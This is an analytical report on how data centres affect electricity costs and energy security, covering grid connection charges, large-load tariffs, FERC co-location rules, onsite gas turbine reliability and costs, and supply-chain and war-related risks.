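A shallow connection charge covers only the equipment that links the customer to the grid, while a deep charge also covers any upstream reinforcement the new load requires. If a data centre needs a $20 million link and $80 million of upgrades to existing lines, it pays $20 million upfront under a shallow charge, and the other $80 million goes into the general grid charges that everyone pays. Under a deep charge, it pays the full $100 million. Deep charges protect other customers, but they can be unfair to the developer whose project pushes a line past its limit, since earlier arrivals used up the spare capacity without paying for it.

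The IEA reports that data centres in Ireland and Singapore pay for their direct connection, while those in PJM and California also pay for applicable grid upgrades. Practice within PJM varies, though. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, describes a contract that the federal regulator, FERC, approved in December 2024. The data centre agreed to pay for its new connection, but the utility, AES, planned to recover the cost of upgrading existing lines from all its transmission customers.

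### How the average can fall while households pay more

A hypothetical utility's grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 20 TWh to households and 30 TWh to businesses. The regulator assigns half the cost to each group. A data centre then connects as a business customer, uses 7.5 TWh a year and needs new lines that cost $100 million a year. The table shows the grid charge per MWh.

| | All customers | Households | Businesses, including the data centre |
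|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $20.0 | $25.0 | $16.7 |
| Households still pay half of all costs | $19.1 | $27.5 | $14.7 |
| Data centre pays for the new lines; households pay half of the rest | $19.1 | $25.0 | $16.0 |

In the second row, the average charge falls by 4%, but a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $2.50 more. The regulator would have to cut households' share from 50% to about 45% to keep that household's bill unchanged.

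Martin and Peskoe give a real example of this problem. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, which it attributed to power plant closures and to data centre growth, mainly in Virginia. It split half the cost among utilities by their share of regional demand and the other half by the benefits it expected each to receive. It assigned about half of the total to Virginia's utilities and a tenth to Maryland's. Each state then used its own formula to divide its share among customers. Maryland's investor-owned utilities assign an average of 66% of transmission costs to households, and the larger of Virginia's two assigns more than half.

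Households benefit from this spending, since new lines can make supply more reliable and give everyone access to cheaper power. Martin and Peskoe accept this, but argue that PJM designed its method for lines with broad public benefits. Their argument is stronger for a $23 million project that Virginia's largest utility proposed in July 2024 to serve one data centre. The state regulator's staff concluded that the project would probably not have been needed yet without that customer. Under the existing tariff, households pay about half of such costs.

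### Special rates for very large customers

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for new customers with very high electricity demand. A data centre's developer must typically post collateral, which the utility can keep if the centre never opens, and state how quickly the centre's load will grow. The customer may also have to pay a minimum bill for up to 20 years and a fee for leaving early.

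AEP Ohio, for example, proposed that data centres should pay for at least 90% of the maximum demand they reserve for ten years. If a developer reserves 1 GW but its load peaks at 500 MW, a grid charge of $50 per kilowatt a year brings in $25 million a year when based on the actual peak, and $45 million with the 90% minimum. If the grid equipment costs $50 million a year, the minimum reduces the annual shortfall from $25 million to $5 million.

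It does so only while the contract lasts. If the utility spreads the cost of its equipment evenly over 40 years, three-quarters of that cost is still unpaid when a ten-year contract ends, and half is unpaid after 20 years. If the data centre closes, other customers may have to pay the remainder unless someone else needs the capacity.

One utility's tariff also cannot protect its neighbours' customers. Utilities near AEP pointed out that PJM shares the cost of some new transmission lines across its region, partly in proportion to demand. If the data centres planned in AEP's area don't open, AEP's share of demand will be lower than expected and its neighbours will have to pay more of the cost.

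Virginia's regulators have approved a separate rate class, starting in January 2027, for customers with loads over 25 MW and load factors over 75%. It includes minimum charges, exit fees and long-term commitments. The load-factor threshold could exclude some large sites, but it covers half-empty data centres with steady loads, where a minimum charge matters most.

In Canada, Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW roughly twice what large customers now pay. Unlike a minimum bill, which guarantees that a customer keeps paying, this changes the price of each unit. Québec has plenty of old, cheap hydropower, so supplying new demand can easily cost more than existing customers pay. Charging new customers a higher rate could keep that extra cost from raising everyone's bills.

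Georgia legislators considered a bill to ban utilities from passing the cost of electricity investments for data centres on to consumers, but abandoned it in favour of more flexible protections. According to the IEA, few US states have passed laws requiring data centres to cover these costs in full. The count of 24 states includes proposals and any state with at least some of these terms, so it does not show that consumers in all those states are fully protected.

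The IEA's doubts about consumer protection are well founded. A minimum bill gives the utility a dependable income, but the rate may be too low to cover the full cost. The utility can then ask its regulator for permission to recover the rest from other customers. The new terms may also not cover investments made before they took effect. If regulators set the rate too high, data centres will subsidise other customers. The IEA considers either outcome possible.

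### Do data centres cover their costs?

Some large customers avoid standard tariffs by negotiating a special contract with the utility. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts with data centres. Regulators often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. They usually agreed to keep the terms confidential, and few outsiders took part, so often no one challenged the utility's figures. In Kansas, regulators may approve a special rate because it benefits the local economy, even if it doesn't cover the utility's costs. Mississippi has removed its regulators' authority to review contracts between utilities and data centres.

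This is good evidence that a subsidy could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show how large any subsidy is, or even that most contracts contain one. The study's clearest case of deliberate cost shifting involves another kind of customer. Internal documents from a lawsuit showed that Duke Energy had offered a large buyer of its power a $325 million discount and planned to recover the money by raising other customers' rates.

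Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that a data centre could also overpay, but think a utility that overcharged would struggle to attract data centres. That argument has weakened since they made it in early 2025, because developers now want power so quickly that some may pay a high price for it.

*Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study for Amazon by the consultancy E3, reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that the Amazon data centres it examined, in four utility territories, paid at least as much as they cost to serve. Some paid more, according to the summary in E3's *Large loads and data centers* (2025). PG&E, one of the four utilities, went further in *How data centers like Amazon's can lower electricity bills* (2026), telling customers that Amazon's payments more than covered the cost of serving its data centres everywhere. PG&E put the surplus from a typical 100 MW site at $3.4 million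 in 2025, rising to $6.1 million by 2030. At a load factor of 85%, the 2025 figure is less than half a cent per kWh, so a small error in the estimated cost could eliminate it.

The study also leaves out some costs. According to POWER Magazine, E3 compared each site's payments with the extra costs attributable to that site, including its connection, but did not model the regional lines and new power plants that many data centres together might require. E3 acknowledged this and referred readers to a study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission.

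E3 and its critics can both be right, because data centres can cover their costs while household bills still rise, as the earlier example shows. In the second row of the table, the data centre pays $14.7/MWh for 7.5 TWh, or $110 million a year. The new lines cost $100 million, so by E3's test the data centre produces a surplus of $10 million. Households nevertheless pay $50 million more in total, because the regulator's formula gives the benefit to existing businesses, which save $60 million.

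E3's later study, *What Dominion’s Residential Rates Would Have Been Without Data Centers* (2026), deals with this problem by estimating household rates directly. The developer CloudHQ commissioned both this study and the earlier one of a hypothetical 100 MW site in Virginia. E3 modelled Dominion's system as if its data centre load had not grown, then compared the resulting household rates for 2023 with the actual rates.

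E3 (2026) modelled 2,187 scenarios without the growth in data centres, in which rates ranged from 13.4 to 13.8 cents/kWh. The actual rate, 13.4 cents, was lower than the rate in 98% of them. A household using 1,000 kWh a month saved about $2 a month on average. The 98% is a share of the scenarios E3 chose to run, not the probability that data centres lowered bills, because all the scenarios could share a mistaken assumption.

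The study's bigger limitation is its year, 2023, which came before PJM's capacity prices rose and before much of the recent growth in AI. It is reasonable evidence only that data centres had not raised Virginia's household rates by then.

### The White House pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) on 4 March 2026. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation to meet their new demand, and to pay the full cost of that generation and of all the grid upgrades their data centres need.

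The third commitment is the most useful for other customers. The companies will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and infrastructure built for them whether or not they use them. The other two concern local jobs and making backup generators available when power is scarce.

The pledge has no legal force, and its text includes no deadline, audit or penalty. Its promises become enforceable only when a utility writes them into a contract or a regulator includes them in a tariff, so the decision still rests with the state commissions.

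In his accompanying statement, President Trump promised more than the companies did. He declared in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) that they "guarantee" that data centres' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. No company can guarantee this by paying for its own plants and lines. If a data centre opens two years before the power plant its owner has ordered, it must meanwhile buy electricity from the same market as everyone else, and its demand can raise the price for all buyers. The pledge also does not refund customers for the capacity costs that PJM's auctions have already set.

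In July, the White House extended the pledge to nearly 200 more participants, including governors, state legislators, developers and power providers (Merino, 2026, *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*). Adding these groups makes sense because technology companies don't set electricity rates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) announced that the pledge would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure reflects how many customers the participants serve or represent, but doesn't show how much of data centres' costs those customers will avoid.

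Mike Jacobs (2026), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and science advocacy group, calls such commitments "words, not promises" in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*. He argues that utilities and data centre companies have passed up many chances to act on them. He also points out that no single politician or agency has the authority to keep all of these costs off consumers' bills.

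Congress has tried to turn the principle into law. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a federal standard under which very large users would pay the full additional cost of the generation, transmission and distribution they require. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) endorsed the principle and the 100 MW threshold, but objected to singling out data centres. The objection is fair, since a factory with the same load can require the same power lines.

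The Senate failed to advance the bill on 30 September, according to *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026). Part of the dispute was over whether Congress or state regulators should decide who bears the costs. The bill might have changed less than its supporters hoped. It would have amended a 1978 law under which state regulators must generally consider rate standards but can reject them. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" the existing spread of large-load tariffs, as quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

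### Data centres next to power plants

A data centre can also connect directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of its grid connection, which is called co-location. The data centre takes most of its electricity from the plant and may need the grid only when the plant breaks down or closes for maintenance.

The IEA warns that co-location can shift costs to other customers in two ways. First, if the plant already exists, its output is no longer available to them, which can raise the market price. An ordinary data centre of the same size would tighten the market by about the same amount, by adding demand instead of removing supply. The second effect is specific to co-location. A data centre that draws little from the grid may also pay little towards it, so other customers pay more per unit for the same lines.

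PJM's old rules made this easier by letting customers with their own generation subtract its output from their load and pay transmission charges only on the difference. In December 2025, FERC found that these rules were no longer reasonable for large loads because they allowed cost shifting, as Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) explains. FERC told PJM to offer other options and settled many of the terms on 18 June in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026).

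A co-located data centre can still pay for ordinary grid service covering its whole load, with interruptible service until PJM finishes the necessary upgrades. It can also reserve a fixed amount of firm service at the ordinary rate and promise not to draw more. PJM then plans the grid to supply that amount. The cheapest choice is non-firm service, which PJM can interrupt first when lines are full.

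The transmission owners wanted to charge as much for non-firm service as for firm service. FERC refused, arguing that a lower price would encourage data centres to use spare capacity on existing lines. Their payments would reduce the charges for firm customers, who had already paid for those lines. This argument depends on the lines having spare capacity.

FERC left open what a data centre should pay if it reserves almost no firm service. If the transmission rate were $50,000 per megawatt a year, a 1,000 MW site that reserved 100 MW of firm service would pay $5 million a year, compared with $50 million for its full load. The transmission owners argued that such a site still depends on the grid to keep its supply stable. They proposed an extra charge on the unreserved part of its load, initially 25.8% of the normal rate before adjustments, which would add about $11.6 million a year in this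 example.

Vistra, a power plant owner, objected that such a site uses the grid only for fine balancing of supply and demand and for help restarting after a blackout. These services make up 0.5% of PJM's bills, and applying that percentage instead would add only about $225,000. The two estimates differ so much because the parties disagree about whether the site is buying access to a working grid or only two small services delivered over it.

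FERC decided that neither the benefits nor their costs were yet clear enough to justify an extra charge. Commissioner Judy Chang supported the delay but worried that co-located sites that contributed little to the grid could shift costs to others, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). She said she was ready to consider further action if this happened. Waiting for evidence is defensible, but if Chang is right, other customers will pay those costs in the meantime.

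The rules are stricter for existing plants. According to the compliance firm Certrec, an owner that switches a plant from supplying the grid to supplying a data centre must pay for any grid upgrades PJM then needs to keep the system reliable. This protects customers from the cost of the upgrades, but it doesn't replace the electricity they used to buy from the plant.

FERC's broader orders on large loads, sent to six grid operators on 18 June, did not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. One of FERC's concerns about PJM was that it lacked a standard agreement to make large customers bear the costs and risks of the transmission upgrades they need, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Orrick's *FERC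 Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports Chang's warning that individually negotiated agreements might not protect other customers well enough. Martin and Peskoe had raised much the same concern about special contracts with utilities.

FERC's powers are limited, however. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan for interrupting large loads, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed their responses to the June orders on 16 November. PJM proposed to study new power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection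 reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC approves all of these proposals, state regulators will still decide how much of each utility's transmission bill its households pay.

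## Onsite gas plants: engineering calculations and satellite tracking

A data centre developer that cannot get a grid connection soon enough can build a gas plant on site. The IEA calculates that this usually costs more than buying from the grid, and that the site needs many more turbines than its load alone would require. Even so, developers have announced more than 100 GW of these plants, nearly all in the United States, because opening a data centre early can earn far more than the added cost of power. As of February 2026, work had not started on three-quarters of the capacity the agency could track by satellite.

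### Why developers don't wait for the grid

A data centre in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that sells data on power projects. One of his examples is a site in Sterling, Virginia, owned by Vantage Data Centers. The local utility told Vantage that a connection would take many years, so the company trucked in eight gas turbines, which have powered the site since September 2025 (Cleanview, *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*).

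Elon Musk's company xAI showed how quickly onsite gas power can be set up. It began bringing mobile gas generators to Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and had its first AI chips running by early September. The IEA notes that xAI initially used more than 400 MW of turbines there but reduced this when a 150 MW grid connection opened. The company then built a second site nearby, and by mid-2026 the two sites had about 1.5 GW of turbines in total.

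Many developers say their plants will supply power until the grid connection arrives and then serve as backup. Others plan to use both the grid and their own plants permanently. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks only 12 large sites that intend to rely mainly on their own power, with 10.6 GW in total, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

Rules can also push developers off the grid. The large-load tariff that AEP Ohio eventually adopted makes data centres pay, for 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they request. Ohio approves onsite plants within 45 days, without a public hearing.

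### How many turbines a site needs

Data centres typically aim to have power 99.999% to 99.9999% of the time, which allows 32 seconds to five minutes of interruption a year. Even the weaker grids in rich countries fail for only five to ten hours a year, and data centres cover those gaps with batteries and backup generators. A single gas turbine is available for 85–95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA therefore estimates that a 1 GW site without a grid connection needs roughly 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines, or more.

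Simple probability gives a similar answer. Suppose the site has 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, and that they fail independently. Ten must run to supply 1 GW. If the site has only ten, all of them work at the same time with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With n turbines, the probability of a shortage is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 9

where k is the number of working turbines and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them from n. Multiplying by 8,760 gives the expected hours of shortage a year.

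| Turbines | Capacity | Time short of full power each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 3,515 hours |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | 171 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 3.7 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

Fourteen turbines are slightly more reliable than a weak grid, and sixteen meet the 99.999% target without backup. If each turbine were available only 85% of the time, the site would need eighteen to cut the shortage to about 4.5 hours.

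Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each breakdown takes away less power. With 26 turbines of 50 MW, also 1.3 GW, the site would be short of power for about two hours a year instead of 27. But the IEA puts their cost at $2,500 per kilowatt, compared with $2,000 for 100 MW turbines, so fourteen of the larger ones would still be cheaper.

The formula makes onsite power look slightly worse than it is. If nine turbines are running, the site still has 900 MW, whereas a grid failure usually cuts off all power. Operators can also schedule maintenance for times when the load is low, but the formula treats every outage as random.

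### What the turbines have in common

A more serious problem is that the turbines may all depend on one gas pipeline. If the pipeline failed for one day every ten years, an average of 2.4 hours a year, a site with fifteen turbines would be short of power for about 2.9 hours a year instead of 28 minutes. A sixteenth turbine would reduce that by only 25 minutes, and adding more could never bring it below 2.4 hours. The IEA suggests turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or separate diesel generators, both of which add to the cost.

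The Vantage site in Virginia had an outage of this kind in July 2026. Williams (2026), in *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*, reported that its turbines went offline and diesel generators ran for almost 24 hours. If eight turbines failed independently and each was available 95% of the time, the chance of finding them all out at a given moment would be about one in 26 billion. The failure almost certainly had a shared cause, which Vantage has not publicly identified. It could have been the gas supply, the controls or the electrical equipment. Sudden swings in an AI site's load also strain every unit at once, and people familiar with the sites told Fortune (2026) of cracked turbines and broken engine parts.

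### What onsite power costs

The IEA calculates the levelised cost of onsite power to compare it with the grid. This is the average cost of each unit of electricity over the plant's life, including construction. The IEA assumes turbines that are 40% efficient, a 7% cost of capital, maintenance of $20 per kilowatt a year and a data centre load factor of 70%. Gas costs about $4 per million Btu in the United States and $12 in Europe.

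| | Onsite gas power | Grid price for industry |
|---|---|---|
| United States, turbines available 95% of the time | Above the grid price in much of the country | As low as $60/MWh in some states |
| United States, turbines available 85% of the time | About $180–220/MWh | As low as $60/MWh in some states |
| European Union | About $190–300/MWh | $150/MWh on average |

The American range of $180–220/MWh looks high for a plant with a long life. Eighteen turbines of 100 MW would cost $3.6 billion, or $340 million a year over 20 years at 7%, plus $36 million a year for maintenance. The data centre uses 6.13 TWh a year, so these fixed costs come to $61/MWh. At 40% efficiency, each MWh takes 8.53 million Btu of gas, which adds $34 and brings the total to about $95/MWh.

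The IEA's list of assumptions omits the plant's lifetime, which could explain the difference. If the developer had to recover its investment in five years, power from the same plant would cost about $183/MWh. The published range may therefore suit a temporary plant better than a permanent one. With fourteen turbines at 95% availability and a 20-year life, the cost is about $82/MWh. Onsite power is more expensive than the cheapest grid power in all of these cases, but the premium could range from about $20 to $160/MWh.

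Gas prices have moved in opposite directions on the two sides of the Atlantic since the IEA made its calculation. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the American benchmark will average $3.37 per million Btu in 2026 and $2.88 in 2027. At those prices, fuel for an onsite plant would cost $25–29/MWh, somewhat less than the IEA assumed. The war in the Middle East has had little effect on the American price because rising production there has more than kept up with domestic and export demand.

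Onsite gas was already a poor choice in Europe, and the war has made it much worse. The European gas benchmark rose from $11.27 in February, before the war, to $28.51 in October. At that price, fuel alone costs $243/MWh, and the IEA's European range rises to about $330–440. Grid electricity has also become more expensive to generate, but efficient gas plants on the grid need less fuel per MWh, and wind, solar and nuclear plants need no gas. *European natural gas prices surge 8.6%* (The News International, 2026) reported that gas had reached €96/MWh by 23 November, which means fuel costs of about €240 per MWh of electricity.

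### Why developers pay the premium

Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Microsoft's agreement to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity in New Jersey supports this figure, since it works out to $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year. If onsite power costs $220/MWh and grid power costs $60/MWh, a 1 GW site pays about $980 million a year more for onsite power, less than a tenth of its revenue.

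Revenue overstates what a developer loses by waiting for the grid, because not all of it is profit and the developer can also put off buying its chips. If the building would otherwise sit empty, onsite power pays as long as the site's profit before this extra cost is more than about 9% of revenue. With the 20-year plant at $95/MWh, the threshold falls to about 2%.

The same reasoning suggests that many developers won't pay for the reliability the IEA assumes. A fourteenth turbine would cost about $21 million a year and prevent about 23 hours of shortage. Those hours would be worth about $29 million in revenue if any shortage shut down the whole site, but only $3 million if the operator could cut a tenth of the load instead. Companies that train AI models can pause and resume from a saved copy. Thomas says data centres typically install just one or two spare units.

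The premium makes sense only until the grid connection arrives. After that, the turbines bring in no extra revenue, but their owner has already paid for them. Running them costs little more than the fuel, at under $30/MWh, so it may be cheaper to keep burning gas than to buy power at $60/MWh. Musfika Mishi of the research firm BloombergNEF warned of this "fossil fuel lock-in" in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Other consumers may also face higher gas prices, since the plants add to demand for the fuel that about 60% of American households use for heating and cooking.

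Developers who pay for onsite generation may not get power any sooner than they would from the grid. The IEA points to long waits for turbines, complicated permits and a lack of pipeline capacity in some places. Axios reported that in July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW campus for Oracle, a decision that could delay the project by years. Nebius has had trouble getting an air permit for its New Jersey plant, and most of the computing capacity it promised Microsoft depends on that plant.

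### What the satellite images showed

The IEA used satellite images to check how many of the announced plants were being built. It could track 63 of them, with a combined capacity of 50 GW, out of a pipeline of more than 75 GW.

| Share of tracked capacity | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation started | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
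| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | About 5% |

Builders started work on roughly 7 GW during the year. At that rate, they would need more than five years to start on the rest. The plants the IEA could not track are probably no further along, because a project without a definite site is hard to find in a satellite image.

Satellite images help check developers' statements. Fermi America's website described its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but Cleanview found no noticeable activity there for months, because the company had not signed a tenant and could not raise the money. Images can also make a project look less advanced than it is, since they don't show whether a developer has ordered its equipment. Some mobile generators take only weeks to install, so a site can look empty in one image and be producing power soon afterwards.

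The IEA projects 15–27 GW of onsite gas capacity at data centres worldwide by 2030, enough to serve 9–20 GW of demand after allowing for spare turbines. In the United States, onsite projects would cover 6–13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

### Newer counts

Construction has sped up since the satellite study, although the counts differ widely. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported BloombergNEF's March figures. Martos (2026) published an August count for Global Energy Monitor, the non-profit whose project list the IEA used. Newsroom America reported Cleanview's latest figures, which are from the autumn.

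| Count | Area | Planned, including under construction | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, March 2026 | World | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Thomas, June 2026 | United States | About 88 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | United States | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | – |
| Newsroom America, November 2026 | United States | Over 110 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

Martos's total is the largest partly because it includes any plant built mainly to serve data centres, even if it is on a different site. Cleanview's figure for capacity under construction rose about fourteenfold, from 1.1 to 15.8 GW, but this must also be partly due to a change in method. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that the amount had roughly quadrupled since June. His June count left out sites where the data centre was being built but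 the power equipment was not yet visible.

The operating figure is probably more reliable, and it has grown faster than Cleanview expected. In June, the company forecast about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Operating capacity had already reached 4.9 GW by November. If builders finish everything now under construction, the United States alone will have about 21 GW. That is near the middle of the IEA's range for the whole world in 2030, so the bottom of the range now looks too low.

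It is much less clear how far capacity could exceed the top of the range. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders. Martos found that more than half of the projects for data centres had not named a manufacturer, and nearly a quarter had no start year. The remaining projects could account for all of those orders, so the two findings are compatible. But a buyer can resell a turbine or use it elsewhere, so an order is weaker evidence that a plant will be built than a foundation is. Historically, only about 30% of proposed American gas projects have reached operation, according to Thomas, quoted by Human Progress. If that held for Martos's 189 GW, about 57 GW would eventually open, though much of it could come after 2030.

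## Energy security: supply chains, conflict and grid reliability

On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia drawing nearly 3.9 GW disconnected from the grid almost at once after a routine transmission disturbance. Grid operators coped, but the episode showed that data centres can make electricity less reliable as well as more expensive. Data centres also depend on minerals, batteries and turbines that few countries or companies produce. The IEA's evidence on these risks is mostly trade data and reports of particular events, which show how exposed data centres and grids are to a disruption, but seldom how likely one is or what it would cost.

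The IEA's *Emergency response and energy security* defines energy security as "the uninterrupted availability of energy sources at an affordable price". Long-term security depends mainly on timely investment in supply, so a five-year wait for a gas turbine is a long-term problem. Short-term security depends on how well the energy system reacts to sudden changes in supply or demand, such as the loss of 3.9 GW of demand.

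The cost of a supply disruption depends on stocks and alternative suppliers as well as import share. Suppose a factory buys 90% of a material from one country, and other suppliers would need a year to replace those imports. An export ban would cut the factory's output for about nine months if it held three months' stock, but it might lose nothing if it held a year's stock. Trade data would show the same 90% in both cases, and they are of little use for predicting whether a government will impose a ban.

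### Parts and minerals from China

AI data centres need new electrical equipment because their servers use so much power in so little space. A rack of NVIDIA's 2020 chips drew about 13 kW. A current rack draws about 130 kW, and the company has announced 600 kW racks. With the usual 400-volt supply, the electrical equipment for such racks would take up as much room as the computers.

Designers therefore plan to switch from alternating current to direct current at 800 volts or more. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so a copper cable with a quarter of the cross-sectional area loses no more than before. Direct current also avoids some of the conversions between the grid and the chip, each of which wastes electricity.

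China has a large share of the supply of several parts for this design, as the IEA's figures show.

| Part | What it does | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium nitride power electronics | Lower the voltage for racks and chips, and protect the equipment | 99% of refined gallium |
| Silicon carbide power electronics | Convert the grid's alternating current to 800-volt direct current, then lower the voltage at the rack | About 50% of supply; 95% of high-purity silicon |
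| Ferrite cores (magnetic ceramic) | Transfer power between circuits in solid-state transformers, which use electronics to control voltage | About 60% of the market |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smooth swings in load and provide backup power | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |

The percentages refer to different stages of production. A company outside China can make gallium nitride chips, but it will probably need Chinese gallium. For batteries, the bottleneck is factories, so a country with its own lithium would still have to build them. An American laboratory has used AI to identify a battery material that could need about 70% less lithium, but this would do little about the shortage of factories outside China. Sodium-ion batteries, a possible alternative, also come almost exclusively from China.

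Ferrite cores are probably the least urgent concern, because large solid-state transformers are not yet commercially available and many data centres will keep using conventional equipment. Silicon carbide may be a bigger worry than might be expected from its 50% share, because competition from fast-growing Chinese producers helped to bankrupt the leading American one in 2025. Buyers currently benefit from the lower prices, but they may eventually have fewer alternative suppliers.

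The IEA reports that some governments have already restricted trade in critical minerals, batteries and battery components. The harm from a ban would depend partly on how much of the banned product data centres need. If a data centre needs only a little gallium, its suppliers can stockpile enough for years at modest cost. Batteries are harder to stockpile because they are bulkier and more expensive to store.

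Data centres also account for only a small part of battery demand. The IEA expects American data centres to have 10–12 GW of onsite battery storage in 2030, compared with more than 90 GW connected directly to the grid. A ban on Chinese batteries would therefore be a much larger problem for the grid than for data centres.

Equipment can be scarce without any trade dispute. Buyers wait two to three years for an ordinary transformer, partly because manufacturers are short of skilled workers and grain-oriented steel, which is used in transformer cores.

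### Orders for gas turbines

World orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, to the second-highest level on record. Data centres caused only part of this increase. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the orders, a third more than in 2024, and data centres contributed little to the growth in electricity demand in most of their countries.

American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025. These figures imply that world orders were about 130 GW that year and that American orders were about 19 GW in 2024. The United States therefore nearly tripled its orders and accounted for roughly two-thirds of the worldwide increase.

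The IEA could trace only about 10% of the American orders, roughly 5 GW, directly to data centres. Another 24 GW was for states where data centres already use a lot of power or are growing fast. If all of that was for data centres too, they would account for more than half of American orders and a little over a fifth of the world's. The true share is probably in between, since utilities in those states also need power for new factories and electric heating, and orders rose sharply in states with few data centres as well.

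Direct orders have probably grown since then. Holbrook and colleagues later counted 75 GW of binding orders for onsite power equipment, far more than the earlier 5 GW, although their count may cover several years and other kinds of equipment.

The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW of turbines a year, and in 2025 buyers ordered more than two years' worth of that output. Companies order early because they fear longer waits, which makes the waits longer. Countries that need new plants to prevent blackouts have to join the same queue as data centre developers elsewhere.

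Delays in building power plants could eventually leave grids short of electricity. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reported on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator in which PJM would, in the worst case, run short on more than 13 days a year. That is over 100 times its planning standard of one day in ten years.

The count of days with shortages is closer to a probability than anything in the trade data, but it applies only in the worst case. PJM and state regulators would have strong reasons to intervene before then, for example by delaying new connections. The count also leaves out how many customers would lose power and for how long, so it cannot be used to estimate what the shortages would cost.

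### The war in the Middle East

Attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones, which the IEA sees as confirmation that data centres are critical infrastructure. This matters particularly for the Gulf states' plans, as developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East. The planned gigawatt-scale sites alone would have about ten times the region's present capacity. In April 2026, the IEA thought the war could affect where companies build data centres and which fuels they choose, but considered its wider effects still unknown.

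The war also disrupted the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to cool their machines and keep them free of contamination. No other gas currently works as well for making advanced chips. Before the war, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium. Strikes damaged Qatari plants, the state producer suspended contractual deliveries, and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up shipments. Spot prices rose sharply.

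The IEA cites two estimates of the loss: a cut of about 14% in Qatar's annual exports, which would be about 5% of world supply, and a temporary loss of about a third of world production. They are compatible if the first measures longer-term damage to Qatar's plants and the second includes everything that could not be produced or shipped for a time.

Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips and had been buying more than half their helium from the Gulf. Stocks of memory chips were already low before the helium shortage, having fallen from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later. Chipmakers kept producing in the spring of 2026 by using stored helium and contracting with other suppliers. The IEA's April projection for data centre electricity use was only slightly lower than its November projection, which suggests that it did not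 expect helium to restrict chip production for long.

The war has also widened the gap between European and American gas prices, which makes the United States more attractive for data centres that run on gas. The gap may matter less for the many sites that buy grid electricity, because power is a small part of a data centre's costs.

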